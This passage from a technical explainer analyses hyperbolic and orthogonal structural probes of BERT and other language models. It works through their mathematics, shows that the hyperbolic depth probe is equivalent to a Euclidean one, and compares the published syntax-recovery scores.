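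Their argument against flat space is again about crowding. A tree of depth $R$ in which every node has $m$ children has $m^{R/2}$ separate subtrees halfway down. If all its leaves must fit into a ball of fixed size in $k$ dimensions, two leaves from different subtrees have to end up very close together. A function that gives these two leaves different labels must change very steeply between them, with a slope of at least the order of

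$$\exp\!\left(\frac{R\log m}{2k}\right).$$

Standard training methods discourage steep functions. Rawal and Vishwanath show that a learner restricted to smooth functions fails on some of these decisions, and that if steep enough functions are allowed, the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with depth. Hyperbolic space has room to keep the subtrees apart, so smooth functions are enough. The number of examples needed then grows only as $mR\log m$, and they prove that no representation can do better.

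The number of dimensions $k$ appears in the denominator, and structural probes usually have a $k$ of 64 or more. For a binary tree of depth 10, the expression is 5.7 in two dimensions but only 1.06 in 64. Even 1.06 overstates the problem for parsing, because such a tree has 1,024 leaves, far more than a sentence has words. Rawal and Vishwanath mention a 2021 reproduction by Bansal and Benton in which Euclidean embeddings caught up with hyperbolic ones at about 50 dimensions.

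The result also depends on the restriction to smooth functions. Rawal and Vishwanath prove that $mR\log m$ examples suffice by using a learner that groups the examples by subcategory and picks the group with the most positive labels. That learner would work with any known representation that keeps the leaves distinct, including a flat one. Their theorem is therefore a reason to prefer hyperbolic vectors when there are few dimensions and the learner must be smooth. It doesn't imply that BERT arranges its words hyperbolically, or that a rank-64 probe should use hyperbolic distances.

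### The Poincaré probe step by step

BERT's activations are Euclidean vectors, so the probe first maps them into the ball in three steps, using operations from *Hyperbolic Neural Networks*.

A matrix $P$ first projects each activation $h$ from BERT's 768 dimensions to $k$ dimensions, as in the original probe. Chen and colleagues set $k$ to 64. The projected vector $Ph$ can have any length.

The exponential map at the origin then moves this vector into the ball. It keeps the direction and shortens the length:

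$$\exp_0(v)=\tanh(\|v\|)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

A vector of length 1 becomes a point 0.76 from the centre of the ball, and one of length 3 becomes a point 0.995 from it. The shortening loses no information, because each point in the ball comes from exactly one vector.

Finally, a second matrix $Q$, with $k$ rows and $k$ columns, transforms the point inside the ball. Ordinary multiplication could push it outside, so the probe uses Möbius multiplication, which Ganea and colleagues define for a matrix $M$ and a point $x$ as

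$$M\otimes x=\tanh\!\left(\frac{\|Mx\|}{\|x\|}\operatorname{artanh}\|x\|\right)\frac{Mx}{\|Mx\|}.$$

Each word now has a point $q=Q\otimes\exp_0(Ph)$ in the ball. For a sentence of $t$ words, the probe minimises one of two losses:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{distance}}=\frac1{t^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-d(q_i,q_j)^2\,\big|,$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{depth}}=\frac1t\sum_i\big|\,\text{depth}(w_i)-d(q_i,0)^2\,\big|.$$

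These are Hewitt and Manning's losses with hyperbolic distance in place of Euclidean distance.

### The two matrices act as one

The second matrix adds 4,096 parameters to the 49,152 in $P$, but it doesn't let the probe represent anything new. To see why, write $v=Ph$ for the projected activation and $p=\exp_0(v)$ for its point in the ball, and assume that neither $v$ nor $Qv$ is zero. By the definition of the exponential map,

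$$p=\frac{\tanh\|v\|}{\|v\|}\,v .$$

The length of $p$ is therefore $\tanh\|v\|$, and taking the inverse gives

$$\operatorname{artanh}\|p\|=\|v\| .$$

Since $p$ is just $v$ multiplied by a positive number, multiplying by $Q$ changes the length of both by the same factor and sends both in the same direction:

$$\frac{\|Qp\|}{\|p\|}=\frac{\|Qv\|}{\|v\|},\qquad \frac{Qp}{\|Qp\|}=\frac{Qv}{\|Qv\|} .$$

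Now put these into the formula for Möbius multiplication:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q\otimes p&=\tanh\!\left(\frac{\|Qp\|}{\|p\|}\operatorname{artanh}\|p\|\right)\frac{Qp}{\|Qp\|}\\
&=\tanh\!\left(\frac{\|Qv\|}{\|v\|}\,\|v\|\right)\frac{Qv}{\|Qv\|}\\
&=\tanh(\|Qv\|)\,\frac{Qv}{\|Qv\|}\\
&=\exp_0(Qv)=\exp_0(QPh).
\end{aligned}
$$

If $Qv$ is zero, both sides are zero. In effect, Möbius multiplication undoes the shortening, applies an ordinary matrix and shortens again, so the probe could multiply the activation by the single matrix $QP$ and apply the exponential map once.

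Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they call the second transformation theoretically redundant and say they use it mainly for numerical stability. Ganea and colleagues had pointed out more generally, three years earlier, that a chain of such operations can essentially be carried out in Euclidean space unless something like a shift inside the ball comes between the steps. The Poincaré probe has no such shift. $Q$ can still affect the result of training, because gradient descent on two multiplied matrices follows a different path from gradient descent on one.

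### The depth probe is Euclidean

The depth loss uses only the distance from each point to the centre. Write $r=\|QPh\|$ for the length of the transformed activation before shortening, so that $\|q\|=\tanh r$. Setting the second point to zero in the distance formula gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
d(q,0)&=\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1+\frac{2\|q\|^2}{1-\|q\|^2}\right)\\
&=\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(\frac{1+\tanh^2 r}{1-\tanh^2 r}\right)\\
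&=\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(\cosh^2 r+\sinh^2 r\right)\\
&=\operatorname{arcosh}(\cosh 2r)=2r .
\end{aligned}
$$

The third line multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $\cosh^2 r$. Squaring the result gives

$$d(q,0)^2=4\,\|QPh\|^2=\|(2QP)h\|^2 .$$

This is Hewitt and Manning's depth probe with $B=2QP$. Hyperbolic and Euclidean depth probes of the same rank can make exactly the same predictions. The curvature has no effect because the exponential map and the hyperbolic distance cancel out along a straight line from the centre.

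Any difference in depth scores between the two kinds of probe, such as the one in Chen and colleagues' results, must therefore come from the rank, the training or the numerical details of the code rather than from hyperbolic geometry.

### Limits in the code

The two derivations assume exact arithmetic, but software for hyperbolic space usually keeps points away from the edge of the ball, where rounding errors are severe. Chen and colleagues write in their code's README that they take the distance function from Geoopt, an open-source library for computing in curved spaces. Geoopt's current version limits the input of the inverse hyperbolic tangent to just below 1, which caps any distance at about 17 and any squared distance at about 280, far above the distances in any sentence's syntax tree.

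Geoopt also has a stricter safeguard, a function that keeps points within 0.996 of the centre when the numbers have 32 bits. A point at that limit has a hyperbolic distance of 6.2 from the centre, or 38.6 after squaring. If the probe applies this function between its two matrices, the equality fails whenever $Ph$ is longer than 3.1, because $Ph$ is in effect shortened to 3.1 before $Q$ acts on it, which a single matrix can't reproduce.

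A probe that fits the trees well should rarely reach this limit. Even the depth probe would reach it only by placing a word more than 38 levels below the root, and almost no sentence has a tree that deep. The limit is more likely to matter early in training, before the matrices are at the right scale. It could then influence which solution training reaches, but that effect would come from the software rather than the geometry.

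### Where pairs of words differ

For pairs of words the curvature does matter. Let $w_i=2QPh_i$ be the vector whose squared length gives the predicted depth, and $\theta$ the angle between $w_i$ and $w_j$. The exponential map preserves directions, so the centre of the ball and the two words form a hyperbolic triangle with sides $\|w_i\|$ and $\|w_j\|$ and the angle $\theta$ between them. The hyperbolic law of cosines gives the third side $d$:

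$$\cosh d=\cosh\|w_i\|\cosh\|w_j\|-\sinh\|w_i\|\sinh\|w_j\|\cos\theta .$$

The ordinary law of cosines, which applies to the Euclidean probe, is

$$d^2=\|w_i\|^2+\|w_j\|^2-2\,\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|\cos\theta=\|w_i-w_j\|^2 .$$

The three quantities combine into the difference between the vectors in the Euclidean formula but not in the hyperbolic one, so the hyperbolic distance also depends on the words' positions. The table compares three pairs of words whose vectors differ by exactly 1.

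| $w_i$ | $w_j$ | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared hyperbolic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | 2.85 |

With the hyperbolic probe, a step straight outwards adds the same distance everywhere, but a step sideways adds more distance the further out it is. The Euclidean probe would predict an edge for all three pairs, while the hyperbolic probe would put the last pair almost three edges apart.

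The hyperbolic probe depends on a centre. Adding the same vector to every activation in a sentence would change the hyperbolic distances between words but not the Euclidean ones. The probe has no term for moving the centre, so the centre is wherever the probe maps an activation of zero. A hyperbolic probe can therefore use information about where words lie relative to the centre, such as a tendency for words deeper in the tree to have longer vectors. A Euclidean distance probe of the same rank can't use this information. If the hyperbolic probe recovers more edges, the extra information may be the reason, whether or not the model organises syntax hyperbolically.

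### The square does not match the theorems

Sarkar's theorem and the growth argument concern tree embeddings in which hyperbolic distance matches tree distance. The Poincaré probe is instead trained so that squared hyperbolic distance matches tree distance, which arranges the points quite differently.

Take "cat", "chased" and "mice", with "chased" in the middle. Each edge has length 1, and 1 squared is still 1. "Cat" and "mice" are two edges apart in the tree, so Sarkar's construction would aim for a distance close to 2 between them, after rescaling. The squared loss aims for $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. With "chased" at the centre, the law of cosines gives the angle between its neighbours:

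$$
\begin{aligned}
\cosh\sqrt2&=\cosh^2 1-\sinh^2 1\,\cos\theta\\
2.178&=2.381-1.381\cos\theta\\
\cos\theta&=0.147,\qquad \theta\approx 82^\circ .
\end{aligned}
$$

In the exact squared Euclidean embedding, the angle is 90°. A right angle in hyperbolic space would make the squared distance 2.29 instead of 2, so the angle must be slightly narrower. The hyperbolic probe's ideal arrangement for these three words is a slightly bent version of the Euclidean one. It is far from tree-like, because the direct route is 29% shorter than the route through the parent, while in a tree-like arrangement the two would be nearly equal.

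Hyperbolic space also loses its advantage in dimensions, at least for an exact fit. If a verb has $m$ neighbours, their directions must all be 82° apart. Directions that all meet at the same acute angle are linearly independent, so $m$ neighbours need $m$ dimensions, as many as with right angles. Sarkar's construction needs only two dimensions for any number of neighbours. Hyperbolic distance might still give a better approximate fit to the squared target when dimensions are scarce, but that doesn't follow from Sarkar's theorem.

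Squaring the distance also keeps words closer to the centre. A word at depth 9 has to be at a distance of 3 from the centre instead of 9, so the probe avoids most of the precision problem. But the edges are then shorter, and Sarkar's construction needs long edges to keep distortion small.

There may be a practical reason to square the distance. De Sa and colleagues point out that the derivative of hyperbolic distance is singular where two points coincide, which can break training by gradient descent, while the derivative of the squared distance is continuous. But the problem is manageable, since Auyespek, Mach and Assylbekov (2021), in *Hyperbolic Embedding for Finding Syntax in BERT*, trained hyperbolic probes on the unsquared distance, the distance that Sarkar's theorem describes.

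## Does the hyperbolic probe recover trees better?

On BERT, the Poincaré probe recovers about four percentage points more of the edges than the linear Euclidean probe. But a Euclidean probe with a simple non-linear step recovers as many as the Poincaré probe, so the gain may have little to do with curvature. In a second study, hyperbolic probes ranked the distances between words more accurately than the Euclidean probe but recovered slightly fewer edges.

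### The 2021 comparison

Chen and colleagues stayed close to the 2019 experiment. They used the same Penn Treebank data, converted the trees with Hewitt and Manning's code and probed the same layers of ELMo and BERT. Their probe had rank 64, and they trained it with the same optimiser, the same initial learning rate and the same limit of 40 passes through the data. These are the scores for the distance probe:

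| Activations | UUAS (%), Euclidean | UUAS (%), hyperbolic | Distance correlation, Euclidean | Distance correlation, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Word positions only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
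| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

On BERT-base, the hyperbolic probe misses 16.3% of the edges instead of 20.2%, which is about a fifth fewer.

The top two rows are baselines without information about sentence structure, and the hyperbolic probe gains nothing on either. Chen and colleagues consider this essential because a probe that was simply a better parser should also do better on the baselines. They conclude that their probe may be more sensitive to syntax already in the activations, but they are careful not to claim that BERT's syntax is hyperbolic.

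### Where the Euclidean scores come from

The Euclidean scores in this comparison are Hewitt and Manning's published results. All 24, counting the depth scores, match their 2019 table to the last digit. A new training run would be unlikely to reproduce them all exactly, especially since Chen and colleagues extracted BERT's activations with their own code and did not fix the random seeds.

The two sets of scores therefore differ in more than geometry. Hewitt and Manning's probes were full-rank, so on BERT-base the matrix had 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, about eleven times as many as the hyperbolic probe's two matrices together. The extra entries probably gave the Euclidean distance probe little advantage, because its UUAS stopped improving at a rank of 64 or 128. The two papers also used different software to extract the activations, and neither reports how much scores vary between runs.

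The row for word positions doesn't compare two probes. Hewitt and Manning's 48.9% is the score of the left-to-right chain, which they drew without training a probe. The hyperbolic 45.7% comes from a trained probe.

An appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper largely settles whether the borrowed scores matter for BERT-base. They retrained a linear Euclidean distance probe and got a UUAS of 79.9% and a correlation of 0.84, almost the same as the 2019 scores. The gain of almost four points on BERT-base is therefore not due to new software. On word positions, the retrained probe reached 48.3%, still above the hyperbolic probe. They give no retrained scores for ELMo's first layer or BERT-large.

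### A non-linear Euclidean probe does as well

The same appendix contains a more important comparison. Because the hyperbolic probe is non-linear, Chen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by also training Euclidean probes with two matrices and a non-linear function between them. The function acts on each number separately. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, while the sigmoid and tanh functions squeeze every number into a fixed range. The resulting UUAS scores, in per cent, were:

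| Activations | Linear Euclidean | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 18.7 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 19.9 |
| ELMo, context-free word vectors | 26.7 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 25.8 |
| Word positions only | 48.3 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.9 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 83.7 |

On BERT, all three non-linear Euclidean probes score slightly above the hyperbolic one, even though their functions were not designed with trees in mind. All four probes have a distance correlation of 0.88. The gain therefore does not require negative curvature.

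The remaining argument for the hyperbolic probe comes from the baselines. The non-linear Euclidean probes gain about three points on random vectors and on context-free word vectors, so they have probably learned something about typical trees that isn't in the activations. The hyperbolic probe gains one point on random vectors and loses one on context-free vectors. From context-free vectors to BERT, the score rises by 53.2 points with the linear probe, 54.7 with the sigmoid probe and 57.9 with the hyperbolic probe. This gives some support to Chen and colleagues' claim about sensitivity, but a difference between two scores is hard to interpret when both depend on how well training went.

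### The gain in depth cannot come from curvature

The hyperbolic depth probe also scored higher than the Euclidean one:

| Activations | Root accuracy (%), Euclidean | Root accuracy (%), hyperbolic | Depth correlation, Euclidean | Depth correlation, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, context-free word vectors | 54.3 | 53.5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
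| BERT-large, layer 15 | 89.4 | 91.1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 90.1 | 91.7 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

But curvature makes no difference for depth. Apart from rounding limits in the software, the full-rank Euclidean probe of 2019 can make every depth prediction that the rank-64 hyperbolic probe can, so the 3.3-point difference in root accuracy on BERT-base must have another cause.

One possible cause is rank, because a full-rank matrix has many more entries to fit and may overfit the training sentences, so a limit of 64 dimensions may help on new ones. Another is training, because the hyperbolic probe's redundant second matrix can change the solution that training reaches. The newly extracted activations may also contribute. Chen and colleagues reported a retrained Euclidean probe for distance alone but not for depth alone, so their results can't separate these causes. A rank-64 Euclidean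 depth probe on the same activations would show how much of the difference training could explain.

The depth scores also weaken the argument from baselines. Chen and colleagues take higher scores on BERT, with no gain on vectors without syntax, as a sign of a more sensitive probe. The depth scores show this pattern, since root accuracy on BERT rose while the depth correlation on context-free word vectors fell from 0.56 to 0.49. But the two geometries are equivalent here, so differences in rank and training are enough to produce the pattern. They may also have contributed to the similar pattern in the distance scores.

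### Long sentences and long edges

Chen and colleagues found that both distance probes worked best on BERT-base's middle layers. The hyperbolic probe did better on longer sentences. Its predicted edges also had a more realistic range of lengths, where an edge's length is the number of positions between its two words in the sentence. It recovered more edges of the types that tend to be long, and on a sample of sentences the two probes' trees differed mainly in their long edges.

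The hyperbolic probe improves on long edges, where the Euclidean probe is weakest because it tends to link words that are close together. Chen and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to deeper syntax, but a long edge need not be deep in the tree. In "The mice that the cat chased yesterday escaped", the edge between "mice" and "escaped" spans the whole relative clause, yet it is attached directly to the root. Long edges also leave more room for improvement, so any better probe might gain most there. The non-linear Euclidean probes would be the natural comparison, but Chen and colleagues report only overall scores for those.

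### Few dimensions and slight curvature

The hyperbolic probe, like the Euclidean one, stops improving at about 64 dimensions. Its advantage is largest at low ranks, and the clearest example is in two dimensions, where Chen and colleagues trained probes with several curvatures on BERT-base. Each probe had to learn distances and depths together. The last column of the table shows how strongly each curvature can affect the predictions, calculated as explained below.

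| Curvature | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root accuracy (%) | Largest effect on squared distances at depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Euclidean) | 24.3 | 0.51 | 77.6 | × 1.00 |
| −0.1 | 38.7 | 0.68 | 80.6 | × 1.18 |
| −0.5 | 39.1 | 0.69 | 80.8 | × 2.17 |
| −1 | 40.5 | 0.70 | 81.5 | × 4.28 |

The hyperbolic plane is much better than the flat one here, but its 40.5% is still below the 48.9% that the left-to-right chain gets without a language model. Sarkar's theorem guarantees that any tree fits in the hyperbolic plane, but a probe has to produce the right arrangement with one linear map shared by all sentences.

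Changing the curvature from 0 to −0.1 adds 14.4 points of UUAS, but changing it from −0.1 to −1 adds only 1.8. This is odd, because a curvature of −0.1 should hardly matter at the distances in question. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026), a study of hyperbolic models for images and text, explains that the effect of curvature $-c$ at distance $\rho$ from the centre depends only on the product $\sqrt c\,\rho$. The study uses a product above 1 as its marker for a noticeable departure from flat space.

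The depth loss pulls a word at depth 5 towards a distance of $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ from the centre. With a curvature of −0.1 the product is 0.71, below the marker, and with a curvature of −1 it is 2.24. Now take two words at this distance from the centre. Compared with flat space, curvature multiplies the squared distance between them by at most

$$\left(\frac{\sinh(\sqrt c\,\rho)}{\sqrt c\,\rho}\right)^2,$$

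and it comes close to this limit only when the two words lie in nearly the same direction. The last column of the table gives the values.

A Euclidean probe could therefore use the matrix trained at curvature −0.1 and make nearly the same predictions for words that are not very deep. It should reach a correlation not far below 0.68, but the one Chen and colleagues trained reached 0.51. Most likely, training got stuck at a poor solution in the flat plane. Slight curvature, or something else in the hyperbolic code, may have helped the hyperbolic probe avoid this. The hyperbolic probe may also have placed words much further from the centre than their depths require, which would make the curvature matter more.

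Chen and colleagues also varied the curvature in their main comparison. Scores were best at a curvature of about −1 and gradually returned to the Euclidean scores as the curvature approached 0, as one would expect if curvature matters. But the optimum depends on the loss, which fixes the scale by setting the target squared distance for every edge to 1, so it isn't simply a measurement of how curved BERT's space is. If the target were 4, the same arrangement of words would be twice as large, and the equivalent curvature would be −0.25.

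### Hyperbolic distance without the square

Auyespek and colleagues trained BERT probes to match tree distance with hyperbolic distance itself instead of its square. They used English trees from Universal Dependencies, so their Euclidean scores can't be copies of the 2019 results. They tried Chen and colleagues' exponential map and two other ways of moving a vector $x$ into the ball, which they call the gnomonic and the hyperboloid mapping:

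$$g(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{1+\|x\|^2}},\qquad h(x)=\frac{x}{1+\sqrt{1+\|x\|^2}}.$$

After either mapping, a second matrix acts on the point by Möbius multiplication. These were the best scores of each method, with the correlations multiplied by 100:

| Probe | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | 79.17 | 80.94 |
| Hyperbolic, gnomonic mapping | 78.51 | 83.79 |
| Hyperbolic, hyperboloid mapping | 78.51 | 83.93 |
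| Hyperbolic, exponential map | 78.82 | 83.96 |

The two new mappings give equivalent probes. If $a$ is the number with $\sinh a=\|x\|$, then $g(x)$ has length $\tanh a$ and $h(x)$ has length $\tanh(a/2)$. Möbius multiplication first undoes the tanh, so the second matrix acts on a vector of length $a$ for $g$ and $a/2$ for $h$. Doubling the matrix for $h$ removes this difference, so the two probes can make identical predictions. The gap of 0.14 between their correlations must therefore come from training, which gives a rough idea of how much small differences in the table mean.

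The hyperbolic probes gain about 3 points in correlation but lose between 0.35 and 0.66 in UUAS. The two scores can diverge because they depend on different pairs of words. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs, and only 19 of them are edges. A probe can raise the correlation by ranking the other 171 pairs better without changing the spanning tree, as long as the short distances stay in the same order.

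The hyperbolic probe's geometry could have helped it more on distant pairs of words. Around a single word, squared Euclidean distance can fit the tree exactly, given enough dimensions. Unsquared hyperbolic distance can't, because edges of length 1 are too short for the curvature to have much effect. Over longer distances, hyperbolic space becomes more tree-like and its fit improves. That would raise the correlation more than UUAS. But Auyespek and colleagues don't break their scores down by distance, so this explanation is only a guess. The best UUAS and best correlation they report for a method may also come from different layers or ranks.

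The hyperbolic probes did better in low dimensions, but the results grew more alike above 16 dimensions. The version with the exponential map also dipped at 16 and 32 dimensions. Auyespek and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic space fits tree-structured data better than Euclidean space. Their correlations and low-dimensional results support this, but their best UUAS does not. Their method has a more secure advantage: its distances obey the triangle inequality, so one can read them as approximate path lengths without taking a root.

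Both studies find that the hyperbolic probe improves distance correlation by about 0.03, although they use different treebanks and only one squares the distance. Only Chen and colleagues also find a gain in UUAS. That gain may depend on squaring the distance, or it may depend on the treebank. Testing a squared hyperbolic probe on Universal Dependencies would distinguish these explanations, but neither team reports one.

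### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published results for the hyperbolic syntax probe on a language model from 2024 to 2026. Research on syntax in these models has continued with squared Euclidean distance. Vigneaux and colleagues and Chen and Chin both used it at rank 64, and Diego-Simón and colleagues built on it to predict the type and direction of each edge. Agarwal and colleagues compared it with an orthogonal probe and with one that predicts each word's head. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) used structural probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to check whether a method for adding syntax to a model had changed the model's activations. The evidence that the hyperbolic probe improves UUAS therefore comes from BERT, where the gain was four points, and ELMo, where it was smaller.

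Two recent studies compared the geometries on newer models, but for other tasks. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to predict entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about its next token. The Euclidean probes ranked unseen pairs of tokens at least as well as the hyperbolic ones. The geometries differed when the probes were used to change the model's activations during problem solving. Of the altered solutions that were originally wrong, the hyperbolic method corrected 15.4% and a Euclidean one 10.6%. The study is another case in which curvature didn't improve prediction, but it has little bearing on syntax because entropy is a single number and not a tree.

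The largest gap between the geometries comes from chains of reasoning. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same architecture trained to reason step by step. It uses 1,000 problems from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, each solved in one to five steps. According to the author's longer account, *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, the probes had five dimensions and learned to predict how many steps apart two points in the reasoning were. The hyperbolic probes had a curvature of −0.5.

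At the last layer tested, the hyperbolic probe reached a rank correlation of 0.967 on both models. The Euclidean probe reached 0.955 on Qwen but only 0.488 on the DeepSeek model, where its average error was 0.562, compared with 0.090 for the hyperbolic probe. The Euclidean probe's correlation on the DeepSeek model was about 0.97 up to layer 21, then fell to 0.842 at layer 23, recovered to 0.906 at layer 25 and dropped to 0.488 at layer 27.

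The author points out that a chain fits exactly into both spaces, since its steps can lie along a straight line, and infers that the advantage "has to come from the representation structure itself". The premise is correct, and it rules out the usual reason for preferring hyperbolic space, because a chain has no branches that need room. But the author doesn't consider the effect of the probe. If a probe moves vectors into the ball with the exponential map, as the Poincaré probe does, hyperbolic distances along a line through the centre are proportional to the distances between the vectors before the map. So if the activations contain a direction along which the steps are evenly spaced, both kinds of probe can use it equally well. Either training failed to find such a direction for the Euclidean probe, or the hyperbolic probe succeeded by using its extra non-linearity. Neither explanation requires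 the model's own geometry to be hyperbolic.

The activation statistics fit a training problem at least as well as they fit the author's explanation. Between layers 25 and 27 of the DeepSeek model, the average length of the activations fell from 1,333 to 782, and the variance of their lengths tripled. Their effective number of dimensions fell from 45.5 to 25.8, while Qwen's last layer still had 43.1. The author suggests that Euclidean distances lose resolution when activations are compressed in this way. But a chain needs only one dimension and the probe has five, so 25.8 should be enough. The activations also became about 20 times more isotropic, which normally means that they point in more varied directions. This is hard to reconcile with a loss of resolution.

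A sudden change of scale, however, could easily upset a probe's training. To keep the numbers stable, the author limited how far a matrix can stretch a vector and rescaled large distances. If these methods worked better for the hyperbolic probe, they could explain part of the gap. The author also loaded the models with weights rounded to 4 bits, and acknowledges that this may affect the activations.

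The choice of tokens made about as much difference as the choice of geometry. In a separate test at the same layer of the DeepSeek model, the hyperbolic probe's correlation was 0.871 on words that mark a step in reasoning, such as "therefore" and "wait", but 0.468 on the last token and 0.390 on an average of all tokens. An easy way to test whether the Euclidean probe's collapse has anything to do with curvature would be to retrain it on activations rescaled to a common size, as Chen and Chin did before probing for syntax.

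## How does an orthogonal probe separate several structures in one space?

An orthogonal probe measures squared Euclidean distance, like Hewitt and Manning's probe, but splits their matrix into a rotation and a list of weights. Several structures can share the rotation while each has its own weights, which lets researchers count the dimensions any two structures have in common. In a middle layer of BERT-large, syntax and a hierarchy of word meanings have no dimensions in common.

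Tomasz Limisiewicz and David Mareček proposed this probe in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*. They trained it on four structures: dependency trees, the hierarchy of the word database WordNet, the order of the words in the sentence, and random trees as a control. The probe separates these structures from each other, but not the grammatical relations within a tree, such as subjects and objects.

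### From one matrix to a rotation and a list of weights

Any matrix $B$ can be written as a product $UDV^\top$, its singular value decomposition. $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix, which stretches each coordinate separately. If $x=h_i-h_j$ is the difference between two activations, the original probe's predicted distance becomes

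$$
\begin{aligned}
\|Bx\|^2&=x^\top V D\,U^\top U\,D V^\top x\\
&=x^\top V D^2 V^\top x=\|D V^\top x\|^2 .
\end{aligned}
$$

$U$ cancels because $U^\top U$ is the identity matrix. It describes a rotation after the stretching, and a rotation doesn't change any length.

The diagonal of $D$ is the scaling vector $\bar d$. If $v_k$ is the $k$-th column of $V$, the predicted distance is

$$\sum_k \bar d_k^{\,2}\,\big(v_k^\top(h_i-h_j)\big)^2 .$$

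The probe rotates the difference between two activations, multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the squares. The depth probe does the same with a single activation $h_i$. A weight of zero removes a dimension, so the number of non-zero weights is the probe's rank. Training determines this rank, whereas Hewitt and Manning chose their probe's rank in advance.

At full rank, the original and the orthogonal probe can make exactly the same predictions. For BERT-large, $B$ has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 entries, but the predictions depend only on the symmetric matrix $A=B^\top B$, which has 524,800 independent entries. An orthogonal matrix of this size has 523,776 degrees of freedom and the scaling vector adds 1,024, for the same total of 524,800. Limisiewicz and Mareček point out that their probe has fewer degrees of freedom than the original. This is true if one counts every entry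 of $B$, but the extra degrees of freedom all belong to $U$, which doesn't affect the predictions.

### One rotation, several scaling vectors

The new parameterisation is useful when the probe learns several tasks at once. All tasks share $V$, and each has its own scaling vector. Each training batch comes from one task and is used to update $V$ and that task's scaling vector. The batches from all tasks are shuffled together.

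Take "cat" and "mice" in "The cat chased mice yesterday". They are two edges apart in the dependency tree. WordNet links each word to a more general one, a relation called hypernymy. The path between the two animals leads from cat to feline, carnivore, placental mammal, rodent and mouse, so they are five edges apart there. Suppose that the activations have only three numbers:

| Word | Activation | After rotation |
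|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.2, 0, 1.4) | (1, 0, 1) |
| chased | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| mice | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

The rotation replaces the first coordinate $x$ and the third coordinate $z$ with $0.8x+0.6z$ and $-0.6x+0.8z$. It preserves distances, so the squared distance between "cat" and "mice" is still 3, but it allows a scaling vector to isolate each structure. With the weights (1, 1, 0), the verb is at squared distance 1 from each noun and the nouns are at squared distance 2 from each other, as in the dependency tree. With the weights (0, 0, √5), the nouns are at squared distance 5 from each other, as in WordNet.

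Sharing one rotation is also a restriction. Suppose the best direction for WordNet lay halfway between the first and third rotated axes. If two words differ by $a$ on the first axis and by $c$ on the third, the right squared distance would be proportional to

$$\frac{(a+c)^2}{2}=\frac{a^2}{2}+ac+\frac{c^2}{2}.$$

Weights on the two axes can produce the squares but not the term $ac$. Rotating the axes to suit WordNet would cause the same problem for syntax.

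Two tasks fit one rotation without loss only if their matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ commute, meaning that $A_1A_2=A_2A_1$. The subspaces they use then consist of a part they share and parts that are perpendicular to each other. An orthogonal probe therefore cannot show two structures at an angle of 45°. If the model arranges them that way, the only sign will be lower scores under joint training.

### Two penalties

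Gradient descent would not keep $V$ orthogonal by itself, so Limisiewicz and Mareček add a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda_O\left(\|V^\top V-I\|_F^2+\|VV^\top-I\|_F^2\right).$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The penalty is zero only if $V$ is exactly orthogonal. For a square matrix the two terms are always equal, so including both doubles the penalty. They set $\lambda_O$ to 0.05 and got the same results with values ten times smaller or larger.

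A second, optional penalty, $\lambda_S\sum_k|\bar d_k|$, pushes the weights towards zero. It takes effect only after the first penalty has fallen below 1.5, because otherwise it could weaken the orthogonality constraint early in training.

Even without the second penalty, most weights shrank to between $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-30}$. Limisiewicz and Mareček attribute this to the orthogonality constraint. The squared weights in the distance formula probably also contribute. The derivative of $\bar d_k^{\,2}$ is $2\bar d_k$, so the closer a weight is to zero, the smaller the gradient that could move it away, and a weight of exactly zero stays at zero.

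### Equal scores, less memorisation

Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes on all 24 layers of BERT-large, using the English Web Treebank. Each structure provides two tasks, distance and depth. For word order, a word's depth is its position in the sentence. For WordNet, the probe learns depths for nouns and verbs, and distances between two nouns or between two verbs in the same sentence.

The table gives Spearman correlations at the best layer for each task, averaged over six runs. The scores for random trees are meant to measure how much a probe memorises, so they come from the training sentences.

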